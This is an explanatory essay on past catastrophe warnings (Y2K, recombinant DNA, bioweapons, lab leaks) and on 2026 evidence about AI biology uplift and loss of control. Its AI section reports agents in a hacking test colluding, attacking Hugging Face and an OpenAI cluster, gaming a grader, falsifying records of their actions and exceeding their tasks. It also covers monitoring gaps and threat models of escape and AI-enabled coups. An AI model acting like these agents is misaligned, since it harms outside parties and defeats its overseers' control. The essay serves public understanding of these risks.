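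Engineers who worked on the repairs, such as Martyn Thomas in Britain, reply that the comparison is unfair. Russia relied less on computers. Countries everywhere ran software from a few large, mostly American suppliers, which had corrected their own products, so late starters got many repairs that others had paid for. Late starters could also copy methods that had already worked, and they had less reason to report small failures. These points explain Russia quite well but are less convincing for Italy and South Korea, which had plenty of banks, factories and power stations with software of their own.

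The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Banks and pension offices clearly had to correct programs that could not handle dates after 1999, and Quiggin did not deny it. He objected that organisations checked everything in advance, when they could have left minor systems alone and repaired the few that broke. He was surely right about photocopiers, but waiting for a power grid to fail would have been reckless. It is much harder to establish how much of the $100 billion went to each kind of system.

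### Averted harm or false alarm?

The harm that people avert is the harm that would have happened if they had not acted, minus the harm that did happen. People can observe only the harm that happened, so each judgment of how much harm they averted depends on how well they can estimate what would have happened otherwise.

Physicists could calculate whether the atmosphere would ignite if nobody took precautions, because nitrogen behaves the same way whatever people do. Their calculations, with help from later measurements, showed that the fear was a false alarm. Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI. Only one government could have taken the risk of ignition, and a handful of physicists decided that the risk was acceptable.

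Ehrlich had named the decade in which mass famine would come and had said that nothing could prevent the deaths, so events could test his forecast. By the 1980s it was plainly wrong. Famine did real harm, but less than he had predicted. Plant breeders prevented some of the deaths he had predicted, but their work was already under way when he made the forecast, so its success doesn't excuse his claim that no emergency programme could help. No single actor could have caused or prevented the disaster, because it depended on the choices of millions of families and farmers, and on governments.

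Repairing the year-2000 bug most likely prevented harm, but less than the warnings implied. The fault was real. Programmers could demonstrate it by setting a computer's clock forward, and the Sheffield case shows what could happen when they missed one. It could cause damage without anyone intending it, because thousands of programmers had built it in by accident. How much damage the repairs prevented is still disputed, because no country as computerised as the United States left its systems unrepaired. The best evidence would be a record of every fault that engineers found before the deadline and what each would have done, but few companies had any reason to publish one.

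## Engineered pandemics: from Asilomar to AI-assisted biology

In July 1974, eleven American molecular biologists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, asked scientists worldwide to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms). The experiments had not hurt anyone, and the likelihood that they would was unknown.

Berg's own plans had started the worry. He had joined DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts how he described the work at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, where about eighty people discussed the hazards until midnight. Berg put off the experiment because a laboratory worker might swallow some of the bacteria, which might spread cancer if they thrived in the gut and passed from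 person to person.

According to *Trust in Science*, the 1974 letter covered two kinds of work: giving self-copying pieces of DNA new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining such pieces to DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. Some scientists already resented such caution. At a 1973 meeting, Francis Black of Yale had complained that safety precautions would mean fewer grants and delay the control of cancer. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes him as saying that "it behooves us to accept some risk", even if five or ten people died.

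The pause lasted until 24–27 February 1975, when about 150 scientists, lawyers and journalists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with graded precautions. Researchers had to plan containment into each experiment and, in the words of *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, match its effectiveness to the estimated risk "as closely as possible". Containment included physical measures, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms, and biological ones, such as strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments.

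The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into rules in June 1976. It began to relax them in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments from them.

### False alarm or contained hazard?

Strict containment probably doesn't explain why recombinant bacteria have caused no known epidemic, because it was relaxed within a few years and exposure then rose enormously. Since 1982 companies have sold insulin made by these bacteria, which they grow in huge tanks under fairly light precautions.

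In the late 1970s Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at the National Institutes of Health also tested the fear directly. They put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into weakened *E. coli* and gave the living bacteria to mice. None of the mice became infected, though tiny doses of the virus itself infect mice easily.

The specific fear that ordinary laboratory bacteria carrying a few foreign genes would start an epidemic was therefore very probably mistaken. It was still reasonable in 1974, and the pause lasted less than a year. Some who signed the letter, notably James Watson, later regretted doing so.

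A broader fear that people could use the new methods to make a germ more dangerous has proved harder to dismiss. In 2011 two laboratories altered a bird influenza virus so that it could spread between mammals. The natural virus often kills the people it infects but rarely passes between them. As *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts, an American advisory board recommended against publishing the work, and influenza researchers declared a moratorium. The journals published the papers in 2012 after the board reversed its advice.

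Asilomar's organisers had also deliberately left one subject off the agenda, which was the use of biology for war.

### A secret programme and a leak

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* records that he signed the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty banning such weapons, in April 1972. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the convention came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Individual scientists had organised Asilomar, while governments had negotiated the convention, which included no inspections.

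The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and greatly expanded its own programme. Around 1973 the government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug enterprise but secretly worked on weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, who moved to the United States in 1992, said it had employed more than 30,000 people and the country had kept tons of smallpox virus ready for use. Nobody outside Russia has been able to check all his claims, but other defectors, Western inspections and President Yeltsin's admissions in 1992 confirmed that the programme was real and very large.

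Biopreparat shows that the Soviet government wanted such weapons badly enough to break a treaty for nearly twenty years, and that making them took a great deal of skilled labour. The same kind of expertise also saved lives. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* reports that a state institute's livestock vaccine cut anthrax in cattle and people tenfold.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Defence Ministry plant in Sverdlovsk. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, but others have claimed many more, and the true toll is unknown. Officials blamed contaminated meat. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. *A Bacillus anthracis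 Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (2016) reports no sign that anyone had genetically altered the strain.

The programme's best-documented victims were citizens of its own country, killed in an accident. The outbreak ended quickly because people almost never catch anthrax from each other, but a contagious pathogen could have kept spreading.

### The influenza of 1977

In May 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in north-east China. It soon reached the Soviet Union and then spread around the world. H1N1 had not circulated among people since 1957, so the virus mostly infected those too young to have been exposed to it. Their illness was usually mild. Estimates of deaths, mainly among older people, vary widely.

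Influenza viruses change constantly as they spread, but this one was almost identical to strains from about 1950, so it had evidently been frozen for most of the time since. *Epidemiological indicators* treats the pandemic as a laboratory accident. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* leaves open a second explanation, that the virus escaped from a trial of a live vaccine. If so, an effort to prevent influenza caused the pandemic. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* reports that experts at a World Health Organization meeting in April 1976 had urged extreme caution about live vaccines made from a related virus.

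The outbreak required neither hostile intent nor advanced skill, because the virus spread by itself once it was out. A similar outbreak nearly happened in early 2005, when laboratories in 18 countries received test kits that contained another extinct influenza type by mistake. Health authorities told the laboratories in April to destroy the samples, and no outbreak followed.

The origin of Covid-19 is disputed. Many virologists think the virus passed from animals to people at a market in Wuhan, where early cases clustered. Others suspect an accident at one of the city's laboratories, which studied related viruses. American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence. In June 2025 an advisory group of the World Health Organization (WHO) said that the available evidence favoured an animal source, but that China had not shared the data needed to rule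 out a laboratory origin. The pandemic therefore cannot be used as evidence about laboratory accidents, but it does show the scale of harm a pandemic can cause. The WHO estimated that some 15 million more people than usual died in 2020 and 2021.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had strong intent, a great deal of money and some members with scientific training. Between 1990 and 1995 it tried to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin, and sprayed both agents in and around Tokyo. These attacks apparently harmed nobody. The anthrax was a strain used in animal vaccines. The sect had more success with nerve gas, which killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo underground in March 1995.

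The sect's failure is the best evidence that the need for skill protects the public. But it is one case, and a better microbiologist might have caught some of the errors, which were basic. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians and killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had spent his career on anthrax. He died before any trial, and some experts still doubt the FBI's conclusion. If it was right, the attacker had the training that Aum's members lacked.

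### What has become easier

Somebody who wanted to do what Aum tried would find several things easier today. Databases publish the genomes of thousands of viruses and bacteria. The price of DNA made to order has fallen from roughly ten dollars a letter around 2000 to less than ten cents. In 2002, American researchers announced that they had made an infectious virus from its published sequence. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) reports that basic kits cost a few hundred dollars online.

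According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI models trained on genomes to write complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, and sixteen of the designs worked. These viruses don't infect people, and the researchers were experts with a laboratory.

Laboratory work remains difficult because much of it depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and can't easily write down. Olvera argues from this, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* (2026), that if a project has seven steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of working, the chance that all seven work is 0.5⁷, or less than 1 per cent. Help with one or two steps raises that chance only slightly.

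The argument is strong for a beginner with a single chance, but weaker for someone who can keep trying. With three tries at each step and a 50 per cent chance of success each time, a person has a 1 − 0.5³ chance of getting through a step, or 87.5 per cent, and a 39 per cent chance of getting through all seven. This assumes that failures take little time or money, are easy to notice and are due to bad luck, which is often untrue in a laboratory. A beginner who doesn't know what went wrong may fail the same way again.

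Few people want to commit mass murder. As David Manheim, who runs a non-profit that studies long-term risks, told Transformer for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, "most people don't want to do terrorism". The worry is that more of the few who do will gain the skill through AI. How much the number of capable people matters is a separate question.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things can take two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria in the wild recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to recognise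 a mirror bacterium. It could then spread unchecked through people, animals and crops.

The authors thought that building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take a major effort. Some of them, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells and stopped. The group asked other scientists not to create mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for the work, unless new evidence showed that it was safe.

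Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where to set limits. Hardly anyone defended making mirror bacteria, but many wanted to continue working with mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Ting Zhu, a biologist who makes such molecules, argued in *Nature* that mirror organisms are far beyond present abilities and that premature restrictions would do harm.

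The warning about mirror bacteria came at a much earlier stage of the technology than the 1974 warning, which came when the experiments were already possible. It is also harder to test, because Martin and Rowe could feed their bacteria to mice, but the only full test of a mirror bacterium would be to make one. For now, the case that mirror bacteria are dangerous rests on inference from partial evidence, as the case against atmospheric ignition did in 1945.

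### A trial with 153 novices

By early 2025 AI models were doing very well in written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virologists on laboratory problems in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. These tests did not show whether a beginner could use that knowledge in a laboratory, and earlier laboratory studies had involved ten people or fewer.

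*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the first large test. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI.

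For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked four hours a day on five tasks. The tasks tested standard laboratory skills and together resembled the making of a virus, though the only virus involved was harmless. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions. The judges did not know which participants had used AI.

The main measure, fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

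The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of AI because the tasks proved harder than expected. Its designers had assumed success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and outside forecasters had guessed 12 and 27 per cent. At the actual success rates, the researchers would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

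Other measures suggest some benefit:

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | no significant difference |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | just short of significance |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | significant |

People with AI also got further, and more of them succeeded at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated an uplift of about 1.4 times on a typical task (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85 per cent probability of any benefit at all. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had made the planned ones uninformative, so it deserves less weight.

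An uplift of 1.4 on each step can multiply into a much larger gain over a whole sequence. In Olvera's example, raising the chance of each step from 50 to 70 per cent raises the chance of completing all seven from 0.8 to 8 per cent. There was no sign of this in the trial. The uplift for the whole core sequence, estimated with the same model, was 1.3, slightly less than for a typical single task.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

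Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI grew less convinced that it helped them, while the people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

Novices did far better on written and computer-based problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices such problems, some lasting up to 13 hours. Answers from novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as answers from those without it, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

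Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found evidence that AI's inability to supply practical skill doesn't fully explain the gap between 4.16 and 1.4. If it did, we could expect the protection to last even as the models improve. The researchers re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one core task that began with planning on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting a key planning choice right. Only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that the rest had failed at the bench. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a workable plan. Measured against those 29, the success rate was 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent of the original 56.

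So bad advice held people back as well as poor manual skill, and the advice is what improves with each new model. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. This doesn't prove that beginners would now succeed, because nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with the 2026 models.

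### What the developers report

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, a report on its pre-release test results. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards because, as Hindustan Times reported, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background make biological weapons. Being unable to rule out this risk is consistent with the trial's findings.

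Anthropic uses two thresholds for the risk that a model helps people make chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the higher one if it could do the same for novel weapons, roughly by replacing or greatly speeding up expert researchers. In June 2026 the company treated Claude Mythos 5 as past the lower threshold and judged that it had not crossed the higher one. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic said, with some uncertainty, that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons.

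The concern has therefore moved partly from beginners to experts, whom the laboratory trial did not study. Anthropic had reported that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a written virology exercise when they used its earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and 0.37 with the internet alone. Even the best plans in a related exercise had serious gaps, and a written plan is still far from a working weapon, as the summer of 2025 showed.

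Companies design and grade these tests themselves. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's finding for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, urged the company to develop new tests with outsiders, run larger trials with people and commission independent assessments. No AI agent is yet known to have started a biological weapons project on its own, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

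Some governments are acting before the evidence is conclusive. In autumn 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, and the United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Checking DNA orders is useful because it doesn't depend on which AI model a customer used or whether somebody had removed its safeguards.

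## Artificial intelligence: the warnings and the evidence so far

AI might contribute to a catastrophe by helping somebody make a pathogen. An older fear is that people will lose control of the machines. For most of a century this fear rested on fiction and theory, but in 2026 people also began to argue about things AI systems had done.

### From the stage to the laboratory

In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, a factory sells artificial workers made of a flesh-like material. Governments buy them as soldiers, one of the factory's scientists makes them more like people, and they rebel and kill everyone except one builder. Čapek was satirising mass production and gave no technical reason why a machine should rebel.

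In 1949 Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician who had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns automatically, wrote an article for the *New York Times* arguing that a machine that learns from experience becomes partly independent of its makers, and so may act against their wishes. The paper did not print it until 2013. By 1960 he could point to a draughts program that had soon learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Wiener warned in *Science* that such machines might act too fast for people to stop them, so people should make sure that the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want. He imagined a computer trained on war games that won on points with a strategy that ruined the country it was supposed to defend.

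The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codes, added the idea of runaway improvement in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all such tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought somebody would probably build it before 2000, but nobody did.

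In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom combined these ideas into an argument for existential risk. He claimed that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, however trivial. Whatever its goal, it would usually achieve more of it by gathering resources and preventing people from switching it off. It might also behave well in tests, then stop behaving well once nobody could correct it. No such system existed, so critics could examine only the argument's logic.

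The developers who signed the 2023 extinction statement were also mostly worried about future systems, as are some of their later warnings. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it "hard to imagine" people staying in control of an AI a thousand times smarter than they were, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, but companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of. OpenAI's August 2026 warning, by contrast, concerned an attack that its own models had already carried out.

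### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began testing how well several of its models could hack. It started tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and bring back a code as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate. It used fewer safeguards than in its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

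About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July, though no person had told them to.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents soon worked out the codes by cheating, but in the reasoning they wrote down as they worked, they wrongly assumed that the program grading them would also check how they had obtained the codes. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging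 Face mainly for clues about the grader. The grader made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. This is fairly close to Wiener's war game, in which the machine pursues points at the expense of the purpose they were meant to serve.

Some agents wrote that the attack was probably outside their task and then joined it anyway. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions. METR found successful falsification, all on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined.

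OpenAI noticed the break-in only on 19 July, six days after it ended. By then, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An internal team had seen forbidden messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what those signs meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed warnings.

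METR's numbers are estimates. Its team of three spent only six days at OpenAI and had to read more than a thousand very long transcripts with AI tools, which the team said were often unreliable. The main facts are much firmer, because OpenAI and Hugging Face also investigated and had little reason to exaggerate.

### Similar incidents, small harms

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* summarises four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September. One model read a person's private information. Another mistook a real business for the fictional target of its test, downloaded customers' data and deleted records. A third broke into unrelated accounts before stopping, and a fourth published malicious software that real systems installed. A Google model broke into three companies in May, according to Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*.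 By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

The harm in all these cases was small compared with the catastrophes people fear. The July attack exposed some of Hugging Face's private data and passwords, but OpenAI's customers lost no data. In another incident, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider but never ran them.

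Faulty tests also explain much of what happened. Anthropic had connected its models to the internet by mistake, so models that it had told to attack an imaginary company could reach a real one. OpenAI had given its agents unsolvable tasks and no safe way to give up. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word "rogue" a misleading comparison with human beings. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report and whose main conclusion was that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

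The absence of malice is only partly reassuring, because neither Wiener's argument nor Bostrom's depends on it. The faults in the tests are more reassuring, because a developer can remove impossible tasks and disconnect a cable. But those faults explain how the agents reached other people's computers better than they explain why the agents attacked them. Developers also keep making mistakes. In September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

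Counts of incidents are harder to interpret. Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the thirty days to 7 August, against a previous peak of 10.5 in March. The centre counts reported incidents, so more use of AI agents, or more journalists looking for stories about them, could explain the 8 per cent rise.

On 1 September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the first of its models to reach that level. In OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, this meant roughly that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A catastrophe through loss of control would require both dangerous abilities, which the rating measures, and dangerous behaviour, which the July attack provides evidence about.

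### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Good's intelligence explosion would start with AI accelerating AI research. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining whether this was happening at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though people still directed the research.

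Employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive. That is compatible with a much smaller overall gain, because work that AI doesn't speed up soon takes most of the time. If AI made half the work twelve times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

times as fast. The estimates also came from informal polls and interviews, so they may simply be too high.

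Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. On 9 November the company reported that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called this judgement uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the two judgements can both be true because the second was about expected future models and the overall rate of progress. Anthropic had not found a doubling in the models it had already observed. METR's interval includes values above and below two, so it doesn't settle whether the pace has doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that July's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold,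 but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

A steady doubling would mean two years' progress every year, which is fast but not explosive. For an explosion, each improvement would have to speed up the next. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, and that METR saw no clear bottleneck. That is a lot to infer from one year at one company, especially as outsiders cannot check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown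 Calls* (2026).

### Three routes to catastrophe

Loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can correct or stop them, might lead to catastrophe as follows:

1. Training rewards results, so a system learns to get them in ways its makers did not intend. *Observed:* OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run behind the July model, and that the training had reinforced it.
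2. The system gets past the barriers around it and cooperates with other agents without permission. *Observed*, during tests and training.
3. It hides its actions from the people in charge. *Partly observed:* the July agents falsified records, but to deceive a grading program.
4. AI speeds up AI research until people can no longer check each system before it helps to build the next. *Partly observed:* research has accelerated, but people still direct it.
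5. A system gathers resources and keeps itself running where its operators cannot reach it. *Inferred:* agents based on an Alibaba model tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission in 2025, but OpenAI was able to stop the July agents once it had noticed them.
6. Systems like this kill most people, or permanently take control of humanity's future. *Inferred.*

The last two steps depend on whether more capable systems will have lasting goals that people cannot change. The July attack provides some evidence for Bostrom's view. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that the group might use later, much as he predicted systems with almost any goal would. But they were trying to pass a test, and many stopped when their runs ended. Nobody has seen an AI system pursue a goal of its own for months against determined opposition.

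Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes the July events as a "significant loss of control" because agents took over part of OpenAI's own computing system. The loss of control was temporary, lasting several days. Planned Obsolescence, the blog of one of METR's investigators, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

Misuse starts with a person who wants to do harm:

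1. Somebody intends a large attack. *Observed*, long before AI, as in the case of Aum Shinrikyo.
2. That person obtains a capable model and avoids its safeguards, or uses an open-weight model without any. *Observed.*
3. The model supplies skill or labour that the attacker lacked. *Partly observed*, mainly in computer crime.
4. The attack cuts off power, water or payments for long enough to kill many people, or releases a pathogen that spreads. *Inferred.*

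A hacker from China allegedly used AI models to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. The hacker also asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell the data, according to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), which reprints an Axios report. AND Magazine's *Part 2*, a commentary that relies on press accounts, reports that the FBI warned in November of hackers using a free AI tool to automate break-ins. Stealing data falls far short of shutting down a country's power supply. Defenders also use AI. While testing its own defences, OpenAI found and reported a serious flaw in a widely used data-compression program.

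In an AI-aided seizure of power, the AI would do as it was told. Rulers have always needed other people, and those people can refuse. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson and colleagues argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle:

1. A small group controls AI far more capable than anyone else's. *Partly observed:* developers use models internally that are more capable than those they sell, but several companies are close together.
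2. The group replaces soldiers, officials and engineers with AI that obeys only its orders. *Inferred* on anything like the scale required.
3. It takes power by force or fraud. *Inferred.*
4. It keeps power permanently, because nobody whose help it needs can desert it. *Inferred.*

This route has the least evidence, but it doesn't require AI to have goals of its own. In November the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that neither government put this in a written statement. Even if this rule were binding, it wouldn't specify how many people had to take part, and a coup is easier if it needs only a few loyal officers.

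### Pauses, appeals and an accord

After the July attack, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs. It stopped training its most capable models again after the September incident. During this second pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of the new defences and repaired the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported weaknesses from an earlier review. One of these weaknesses could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had corrected the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

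In an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the whole industry to slow down. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies, developers to coordinate how fast they advanced, and governments to cooperate. Among other dangers, he warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, called that scenario "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*.

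OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the appeal to "pace the frontier", while Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, opposed it. The companies committed to little by supporting it. METR was examining Anthropic's research when Amodei published his essay, and it found that the company was advancing about twice as fast as a year before. This suggests that appeals without enforcement change little, though it is not necessarily evidence of hypocrisy, because a company that slows down alone may only lose its lead.

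Some politicians wanted binding rules. The leaders of Finland and Norway called in September for compulsory tests before release and a legal ban on systems that failed them. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

The American government chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. The accord became somewhat more definite on 3 December, when officials and the companies agreed on dates. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum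 internal standards in place a month later (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", as happened in July.

### Rehearsing the day after

In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI disaster. They thought the most likely disaster was a cyberattack that shut down banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that it holds such exercises but said it did not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

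American civil defence drills taught people to take cover, whereas the AI companies' planning, according to Axios, dealt mainly with the public and political revolt that would follow a disaster and with educating members of Congress before one. Executives knew that regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

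In *The Day After 2*, Sean Lawson (2026), who studies how people talk about cyberattacks, recognised an old script in which catastrophe is certain, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards unless the story frightens it into acting sooner. The name comes from *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. In the 1990s the research organisation RAND turned "the day after" into a method for planning exercises. In one of its scenarios, published in 1996, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on the United States and its neighbours. Lawson points out that in the 2026 war with Iran, cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

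He accepts planning for emergencies but objects that the exercises also work as marketing, because they present Congress with a story that suits the companies, and that reporters then treat the story as evidence of the danger. He is right that the story is no more evidence than Operation Alert's death tolls were. But his criticism does not apply to the July attack, which nobody scripted and which embarrassed the company that reported it.

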